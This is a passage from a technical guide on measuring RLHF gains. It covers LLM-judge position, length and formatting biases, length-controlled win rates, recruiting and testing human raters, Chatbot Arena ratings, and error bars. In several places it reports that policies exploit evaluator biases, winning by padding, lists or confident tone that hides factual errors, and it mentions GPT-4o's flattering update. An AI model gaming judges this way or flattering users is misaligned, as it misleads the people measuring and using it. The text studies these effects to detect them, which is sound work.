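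Small judges often pick a different winner when the order of two answers is swapped, which should never happen. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested mostly larger judges in March and April 2026. When the answers swapped places, the median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the same model writes both answers and the questions are harder. GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench. A policy's answers often resemble those of its starting model, so a team comparing the two should expect more reversals than MT-Bench suggests. The order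 rarely matters when one model is much stronger. Ayyagari compared two models from different tiers, and both of his judges picked the same winner in all ten reruns in either order.

Some verdicts change when the two answers are swapped only because the judge is inconsistent, even on identical prompts. To correct for this noise, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed on swapping. On pairs from preference datasets, 9% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts changed on repetition. After the subtraction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

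The prompt in that experiment told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, which may have helped the newer judges. The eight typed decision models in the same test, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, all had a position bias despite this instruction. For one of them, swapping the answers changed 24 more verdicts in 100 than expected by chance.

Reversals distort a win rate when they favor one position. Norman and colleagues measured this position bias as the distance between 50% and the win rate of the answer shown first, over both orders. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen judge was also the most consistent across runs in the study, scoring 0.99 out of 1, so repeating an evaluation in the same order doesn't reveal position bias.

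Even the position a judge favors can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same judge compared summaries and chose whichever came second on 273 pairs and whichever came first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one, although its bias on MT-Bench was only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' test. A judge that was balanced in someone else's test may therefore be biased on a team's own prompts.

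Giving the judge two identical answers is a poor test of position bias, because the judge can declare a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges with this test. But when GPT-4o judged ordinary pairs in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict reversed, its share of ties rose from 4% to 21%.

### Balancing the order

Suppose a judge sees every pair of responses in both orders. The policy wins both times on 45% of prompts, only when shown first on 25%, only when shown second on 5%, and neither time on 25%. Its win rate would be 70% if it were always shown first and 50% if it were always shown second. Averaging the two orders gives 60%.

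Counting each reversal as a tie also gives 60%, because the policy gets 45 points for its clear wins and half of the 30 points for reversals. The two methods differ only if someone then drops the ties, which raises the figure to 64% (45/70).

Half a point is a fair score for a reversal because reversed verdicts contain little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts on JudgeBench, with the responses in one order, against the known answers. The verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. If the policy is better on the prompts where the judge reverses itself, its 60% score understates its lead.

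Soumik advises against swapping on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Counting reversed verdicts as ties lowered the five judges' agreement with the labels by 1.5 to 11.1 points. But LLMBar has no true ties, and the study scored every tie as an error, so this objection doesn't apply to a win rate.

Randomizing the order also gives 60% on average and needs only one call per prompt. Assigning exactly half the prompts to each order is better than flipping a coin for each prompt, because coin flips could put the policy first on, say, 430 of 800 prompts, and the expected win rate would then be 60.75%.

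With 800 prompts, judging each pair once gives this example a standard error of about 1.7 points, and judging it in both orders gives 1.4 points. A team with plenty of prompts can instead judge 1,600 of them once each, which takes the same number of calls as judging 800 in both orders and reduces the standard error to 1.2 points. Judging both orders is more useful when prompts are scarce, and it also shows how often the judge's verdict changes with the order. If the judge returns probabilities, a team can average the two probabilities instead of the verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of their typed decision models by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

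### A bias that people and reward models share

Part of RLHF's measured gain can come from length alone. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported that most of the increase in reward in its experiments came from longer answers. Training on a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model.

Reward models, LLM judges and people can all favor longer answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite pairs of answers that people had compared, making the better answer shorter and the worse one longer. They kept only the pairs that a strong judge still ranked as people had. Seven reward models switched to the worse answer on 12.5% to 38.2% of the pairs they had originally judged correctly. Among the LLM judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched on 11% and GPT-3.5 on 66%. AlpacaEval originally left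 length uncontrolled because human annotators had shown similar biases, according to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

Human labels may fail to reveal a judge's bias toward padded answers. If labelers also prefer padded answers, the judge will appear accurate, and a test for errors it shares with the reward model will miss the bias.

It is less clear how much current LLM judges favor length. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict for all 21 judges, and suggest that length bias is now a small concern under ordinary pairwise instructions. But their measure doesn't hold quality constant. A fair judge should show some correlation wherever longer answers are better, so a value near zero is hard to interpret.

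Soumik separated length from content more directly. Each of 50 pairs contained a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version with no new facts, averaging 178 words. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was instead a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favored padding could detect missing content.

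The length bias may have changed direction. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five LLM judges from 2026 switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The judges were instructed to ignore length, but penalizing padding may be sound judgment, since the two answers differed mainly in clarity and padding makes an answer less clear. But a judge that penalizes length in general will understate the gain of a policy whose longer answers are more useful. Adding padding to test answers shows whether a particular judge rewards or penalizes it.

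### Removing the length term

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It does this with a logistic regression, a model in which several terms add up to the log-odds of winning. For an evaluated model m and a comparison model b,

$$\log\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{1-P(m \text{ wins})} = \theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length}_m-\text{length}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + \psi\gamma_x$$

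θ measures how much better m is than b in general. The second term is the effect of length, based on the difference in length between the two answers divided by its standard deviation over the prompts. The tanh function levels off, so another 100 words matter less when one answer is already much longer. In the last term, γ measures how difficult prompt x is for the comparison model, and ψ lets m's advantage vary with that difficulty.

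After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, predict the result for each prompt and average the predictions. Suppose the raw win rate is 60% and the length term is 0.30 on every prompt. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%, so more than two-thirds of the raw lead over 50% is associated with length.

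The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 52.6% into 47.4%. The fitted φ can be negative, in which case the correction raises the win rate of a model with longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against the ordinary answers of the November 2023 GPT-4 model.

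| Model and score | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023), raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

A one-sentence instruction to give more detail raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers to 64%, without any training. Correcting for length removed most of that gain. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the instruction after the correction, which could be remaining length bias or a real improvement.

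Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard", because its voters may care about surface features too. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that they had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

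Developers could try to exploit the correction by cutting short the answers on which their model does badly. Those losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on the size of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model before attributing it to length.

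AlpacaEval estimated prompt difficulty from more than 120 models' results on the same prompts. A team comparing one policy P with its starting model S has only one comparison per prompt, which isn't enough to tell which prompts are hard. The simplest substitute is to drop the difficulty term and keep the other two. This works best if P's answers are sometimes shorter than S's. If P's answer is longer on 780 of 800 prompts, the estimate for equal lengths depends on the other 20 and on the assumed shape of the curve.

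### When longer answers are better

A length correction can discount real improvements in quality. Suppose a user asks how to install a program, which takes six steps. S gives four of them and P gives all six, so P's answer is longer because it is complete. If P often improves answers this way, the regression will attribute part of P's success to length, just as it would if P won by repeating itself to a judge that favors long answers.

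Dubois and colleagues reply that the corrected rate estimates what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal, which helps check whether P has learned more than to write at length. A developer who wants to know whether users are better off also needs to count the useful material that made the answers longer. If the extra length has some value, but less than the judge gives it, the true win rate in the example lies between 52.6% and 60%. A report should include both figures, along with the average length of each model's answers.

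Comparing answers of similar length avoids relying on the assumed curve. A team can compare the models only on prompts where their answers differ in length by, say, less than 10%. But those prompts may be unusual, since a model that normally writes more might match the other's length only on simple questions. The team can also generate several answers from S for each prompt and compare P's answer with the one closest in length. This keeps more prompts but no longer tests S as people would use it.

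Zhengyu Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to split a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. In the installation example, adding P's two missing steps would increase information mass, while a false statement would lower desirability however long the answer is. The split shows why a judge might reasonably favor a longer answer, but someone still has to decide how much the extra information is worth to the user.

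One check is to add a third competitor, which is S instructed to answer in detail. If this version beats ordinary S about as often as P does, then by the judge's standard RLHF has achieved little that a sentence in the prompt couldn't. P's win rate against the detailed version shows whether P learned anything beyond length, though the instruction may also make S add useful content.

### Formatting, tone and other surface features

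Chatbot Arena's style control, introduced in 2024, extends the regression to formatting. It adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, then estimates each model's rating with the effects of those differences removed. The Arena applies this to human votes, but the same regression works on an LLM judge's verdicts. If RLHF made answers longer and added lists at the same time, the regression may not separate their effects on the verdicts well, so removing both effects together is more reliable than interpreting either one alone.

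Formatting can influence judges more than length does. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, in both orders. On the scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, so some of it may arise because markdown makes the content easier to read.

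Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap suggests that most of these judges favor formatting much more than readers do.

Reward models have the same weakness. In Zhou and colleagues' test, attractive formatting on the worse answer made reward models choose wrongly in 20% to 50% of the comparisons they had otherwise judged correctly. This may explain results like Eisenstein and colleagues', where half of a policy's answers became lists. A judge biased toward lists will score such a change as an improvement.

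Stripping the markdown from both answers before judging is simpler than a regression, but it also removes structure that readers need, such as tables and code blocks. A team can judge the answers with and without formatting and report both win rates. If P's lead disappears without the formatting, the content of its answers probably hasn't improved much.

Tone and citations also influence judges. Lukassen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. The LLM judges from 2026 were affected similarly. Judges from both groups also rejected better answers that contained an invented and sometimes implausible citation. Penalizing a fake source may be correct, and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear. These results don't establish how judges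 treat real sources or a naturally warm tone, but a policy that learns to use either could lose points for it.

No fixed list covers every such feature. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A language model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to known biases, and the judge under test explains each mistake it then makes. The language model proposes new biases from those explanations. The method keeps a proposed bias if rewriting the wrong answers to appeal to it raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench. It found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for novel information. Some of these may be noise, because any increase in the error rate was enough to keep a bias. On a harder version of JudgeBench built with the method, four of five strong judges did no better than guessing.

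### Which corrections worked

Soumik compared nine methods, and the combination of swapping, reasoning and a rubric was the best on MT-Bench for three of the five judges. The table shows its effect on agreement and on length bias. The length column uses the expanded answers described earlier, and a positive score means the judge prefers the longer answer.

| Judge | Agreement with people, simple prompt | Agreement with people, combined method | Length bias, simple prompt | Length bias, combined method |
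|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined method made four of the five judges favor padded answers more, including all three whose agreement with people clearly rose. With only 50 pairs per judge, the individual changes are uncertain, but none of the nine methods reliably reduced length bias. This is a serious limitation for evaluating RLHF, because a prompt that makes the judge agree more with people on ordinary pairs may also make it favor a policy that has learned to write at length.

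Reasoning did lower the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its effect on position bias is less clear. Adding reasoning and a rubric made Claude more consistent between orders, reducing its ties from 33% to 12.5%. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer extreme cases of position bias when judges don't reason first. Judges still need to see each pair of responses in both orders, whether or not they reason first.

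A team can also train its own judge to resist these biases. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers containing features such as extra length, confident wording or attractive formatting. After training, such features overturned 10.8% of the model's correct verdicts, down from 26.9%. The same training without the biased examples lowered the share only to 20.7%. However, the model trained with the biased examples was slightly less accurate on JudgeBench, scoring 49.7% compared with 53.4% without them. The test covered the same kinds of bias as the training, so the judge may still be vulnerable to others.

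## Running a human preference evaluation

Most checks on an LLM judge need human labels, and for an important result, human raters may also make the main judgment. But raters make errors too, and the score they produce depends heavily on who they are and how the team sets up their work.

### Whom to recruit

Crowdworkers can judge responses to everyday requests cheaply. Medical, legal or programming answers need specialist judges, because a wrong answer can look right to anyone else. A model's own users have the advantage of knowing what they meant by their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues note that their hired labelers had to infer this and could get it wrong.

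Raters should not include anyone who labeled the training data. To avoid this overlap, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group through the same vendors that supplied the original labelers, Upwork and Scale AI. The new group still preferred every InstructGPT model to GPT-3 by a wide margin, so the gain did not come only from the particular tastes of the about 40 original labelers.

The result is less reassuring for small gains. The original labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and their particular tastes could hardly explain a lead that large. But if a policy beats its starting model only 55% to 45%, a quirk in the labelers' tastes that raised its win rate by five points would account for the whole gain. Recruiting new labelers from the same vendors also doesn't remove any preference that those vendors' workers share.

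### Testing the raters

Screening labelers doesn't guarantee that they will agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues screened their original labelers for agreement with the researchers (with a cutoff of about 75%) and for skill at handling sensitive requests. Those labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for the separate group, which wasn't screened.

Dubois and colleagues used a simpler test for AlpacaFarm. Five of the authors judged a set of answer pairs and picked 25 on which most of them agreed. They gave these pairs to 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who matched the authors' choices more than 70% of the time. Someone who guessed would pass about 2% of the time, so the test removes nearly all guessers. It can't rank the other workers precisely, since a worker whose long-run agreement with the authors is exactly 70% would pass only about half the time.

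Such a test also selects people who share the researchers' tastes. Using pairs in which one answer has a definite fault, such as a wrong date or an ignored instruction, reduces this problem. Dubois and colleagues later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A stricter cutoff for agreement with GPT-4 would be a mistake, because it would make the human raters resemble the LLM judge they are supposed to check.

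The AlpacaFarm paper describes only one pool of workers, who apparently both labeled the training pairs and judged the finished models. If so, its human win rates lack the protection that InstructGPT's separate group of judges provided.

### Instructions and presentation

Raters need written criteria for what to prioritize when two good qualities conflict. AlpacaFarm asked workers to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate and whether they liked its style, but left the decision to their own preference. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Labelers could still favor an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice.

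Those instructions were for the final evaluation. The same team had put helpfulness first when labeling training data. The evaluation was therefore a closer measure of what Ouyang and colleagues cared about than the reward model was, but some labelers had to change their standard partway through the project.

Raters should also be able to judge each criterion from the text in front of them. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate about how someone might use it. They instead asked about more specific features, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group.

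As with an LLM judge, the team hides the models' names and randomizes the order of the answers. AlpacaFarm let workers mark either answer as "better" or "slightly better", and they chose "slightly better" for about 18% of pairs. Some of those pairs differed only in punctuation, and a "tie" button would suit them better.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested their crowdworkers' attention by sometimes showing an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The order of questions also mattered, because specific errors were more strongly related to the overall score when workers had to look for them first. A team that wants both error checks and overall scores can collect them from separate groups of workers, as Hosking and colleagues did.

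### Time and access to sources

AlpacaFarm's workers earned a median of $21 an hour, and judging one model on 805 prompts cost $242, or 30 cents per pair of answers. At that wage, 30 cents pays for about 51 seconds of work, which is enough time to read two answers of at most 300 tokens each but hardly enough to check a claim.

Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median earnings were above £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven or more kinds of error. Paying per item rewards speed, so letting raters look up facts achieves little unless the pay also covers the time it takes. Paying by the hour, or asking raters to link the source they used, would give them more reason to check facts.

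Some prompts include the text that raters need to check an answer for made-up information. When the task was to summarize a supplied text or answer questions about it, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

### What low agreement means

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons. That can be enough for a win rate, but measuring agreement requires several people to judge at least some of the same pairs. Hosking and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 200 randomly chosen pairs.

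AlpacaFarm's 66% is how often one person agrees with the majority of three others, whereas InstructGPT's 73% is how often two people agree. Suppose all raters share one standard and make independent errors at the same rate. Then 66% agreement with a majority of three means that each rater picks the better answer about 74% of the time, and that two raters agree only about 62% of the time. The majority of three would be right on 83% of pairs, and a majority of five on 89%.

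More votes help this much only if the disagreement is random. It could also come from real differences in taste or from criteria that people interpret differently. To find out, a team can have two people judge the same 200 pairs, then judge them again two weeks later with the order of the answers swapped.

If two raters each agree with their own earlier verdicts 75% of the time and with each other 74% of the time, their disagreement is mostly noise. If each agrees with their own verdicts 92% of the time but with the other rater only 70%, they are applying different standards. The team can then read the pairs on which the two consistently differ and write a rule for the recurring conflict, such as whether a thorough answer with a small error beats a short correct one. If agreement on new pairs rises to 88%, the criteria were unclear. If it stays near 70%, the two raters probably want different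 things, which a majority vote would hide but separate win rates for each group of raters would show.

When two raters disagree, one rater's lack of knowledge can look like a difference in taste, because someone who doesn't know that a claim is false will accept it each time they rate it. Showing both raters a reliable source distinguishes lack of knowledge from taste. Measuring agreement on each criterion also helps locate the problem. In Hosking and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take more effort to find.

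### Raters trust confident answers

Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. Hosking and colleagues instructed several models to answer cautiously, normally or assertively, without telling the crowdworkers who rated the answers. The crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the authors marked as factually wrong |
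|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the authors', with crowdworkers rating the assertive answers most accurate and the authors finding the most errors in them. The 300 answers covered five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be. The authors' labels aren't perfectly neutral, since the authors knew what they were testing and could probably recognize an assertive answer.

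Confident answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. A policy that learns to sound certain can therefore score higher both because raters prefer confident answers and because they are less likely to notice its mistakes. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too. Later work tested directly whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's answers.

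A bad first impression can also influence raters' judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer next to the wrong prompt, raters marked more factual errors in it, even though they had passed an attention check and the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt.

AlpacaFarm's workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Some of those answers were presumably better, but Dubois and colleagues suspect that length affected one surprising result, in which the small PPO policy trained on people's choices had a win rate about 2 points higher than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was instructed to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, it did much better than the policy in a later test with an LLM judge.

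To limit these biases, a team can have specialists fact-check a random sample of each model's answers without regard to style, and report the error rates beside the win rate. If the policy wins more comparisons but also makes more errors, the crowd's preference isn't good evidence of improvement.

### Turning public votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, relies on volunteers. They can vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", and they learn the models' names only after voting. They are real users asking their own questions, but nobody tests them or tells them what criteria to use.

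Models face different opponents, so the Arena doesn't simply rank them by how often they win. It fits the Bradley-Terry model from reward modeling, with one rating R for each language model instead of a score for each answer. On the scale that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_a - R_b)/400}}$$

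On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a 20-point lead to 53%. A model can therefore gain several places on a leaderboard while winning only slightly more often against any given opponent.

Giving each model a single rating means assuming that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The votes must also link all the models, directly or through shared opponents. The site picks high-rated models and those with uncertain ratings more often, and reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings.

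The Arena also has enough votes to show slow changes in people's standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same voter, identified by network address. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

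A team that rates S on a seven-point scale in January and its policy in December may underestimate the gain, because the raters have become harder to please. Judging both models side by side in December avoids the problem. If the team needs single ratings over a long period, it can mix in answers from unchanged models and use them to measure the drift. Chen and colleagues used other models' votes in this way, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

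### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the matchups, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers.

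LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added the public version to the site and promised to update its policies. The votes were presumably a fair record of what visitors liked, but they were for a different model from the one people could download.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test several variants, choose the one with the best rating and keep the other results private. The authors had a stake in the matter, since some worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

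Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. However, choosing the higher of two noisy ratings still inflates the result. With margins of about 20 points either way, the higher-rated of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 20 points too high.

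The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena replied that the simulation's spread between variants was arbitrary. It estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes arrived.

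Part of this disagreement arises because LMArena's estimate covers luck, which new votes remove, while the simulated variants also differed in how much voters liked them. A variant chosen because voters like it more keeps its advantage as new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But if voters prefer a variant for its confident tone or emojis, new votes from similar people will show the same preference, much as GPT-4o's users in A/B tests preferred its flattering update. Picking the best of 27 variants by their ratings is best-of-n with the voters in place of the reward model, so those voters are no longer an independent judge of the winner.

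Access to the Arena's prompts could give developers another advantage. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was 70% from the Arena, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose to 49.9%, compared with 23.5% without any Arena data. LMArena pointed out that an LLM judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how much Arena voters would prefer the model. Even so, the result is another reason to keep training and test prompts separate.

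The rules that LMArena (2025) published in September limit the leaderboard to publicly available models. A rating based on pre-release votes is marked preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and retired models appear on a public list. All developers may test several private variants, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of variants and for permanent publication of every result. The rules set no fixed limit, and LMArena still sends the results for unreleased models only to their developers, so readers can't tell how many variants a developer tried.

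The same problem arises inside a company when a team uses human ratings to choose among checkpoints. The team can choose a checkpoint with one group of raters and one set of prompts, then have different raters compare it with S on new prompts. The report should give only the second result as the measured gain and state how many checkpoints the team considered.

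## Turning verdicts into an estimate with an error bar

A win rate depends partly on which prompts are in the test. The judge in the 800-prompt plan gave the policy P a win rate of 57.5% over its starting model S, but another 800 prompts from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. The judge also disagrees with people on some pairs, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that error, so the error bar has to cover it as well as the variation between sets of prompts.

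### How many prompts are enough

A win rate is an average of scores (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), so its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With the plan's 380 wins, 160 ties and 260 losses, the win rate is 57.5%, the standard deviation is 0.44 and the standard error is 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the win rate, from 54.4% to 60.6%.

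A common shortcut, √(p(1−p)/n), is correct only when every score is 0 or 1. Here it would give 1.7 points, which is slightly too wide. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that Meta's Llama 3 report mistakenly used it for fractional scores.

A team should decide before the evaluation how small a difference it needs to detect. For a win rate, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

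where δ is the distance from 50% and σ² is the variance of the scores, which is about 0.25 near parity if there are no ties. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 785 prompts. A win rate of 60% takes about 200, and 52% takes about 4,900. Ties reduce the variance, so if a fifth of the pairs are ties, about 630 prompts are enough to detect 55%.

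If the judge grades each answer separately, the team should subtract S's grade from P's on each prompt and average the differences. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtracting removes that shared variation. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores cuts the variance by a third. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates sample sizes for two models graded this way and can simulate the effect of shared difficulty.

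### Repeated judgments are not new prompts

Suppose the judge evaluates each of 800 pairs five times. Treating the 4,000 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points, but the evaluation still covers only 800 prompts. If x is the average score that a prompt would get over endless repeats, and v is the variance of single verdicts around that average, then with K repeats per prompt

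$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{mean}(v)/K}{n}$$

Repeating the judgments shrinks only the second term. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts on repetition, which corresponds to a mean v of 0.045 out of a total variance of about 0.25. Judging each prompt five times would therefore lower the standard error on 800 prompts from 1.77 points to 1.64. The team can average the five verdicts for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 800 averages.

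Generating new answers can help more, because a model's answers to the same prompt may vary a lot in quality. In Miller's example with 198 questions and invented variances, generating ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation between answers prediction noise, and calls variation from the choice of questions data noise. Generating more answers per question reduces only prediction noise.

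Different prompts from the same customer, document or conversation can also partly repeat one another. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Suppose 100 customers supply eight prompts each, and scores on the same customer's prompts have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as large, so the 800 prompts are equivalent to about 470 independent ones. With few groups, even clustered standard errors are too small, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out.

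None of these error bars includes the uncertainty from the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this uncertainty by having three judges rate the safety of 141 answers. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 44% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular answers added 17%. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, but would take nine times as many calls as a single judge and prompt. Adding two more prompt versions and repeating every call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

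Messing's judges rated each answer on its own, so a strict judge lowered every model's score. Much of that effect would cancel in a comparison between P and S.

### Correcting the judge's error rates

Suppose people have labeled some of the pairs, and set ties aside for now. The judge's sensitivity is the share of P's human-judged wins that the judge also counts as wins. Its specificity is the share of P's human-judged losses that the judge also counts as losses. The observed win rate mixes correctly identified wins with losses that the judge mistook for wins:

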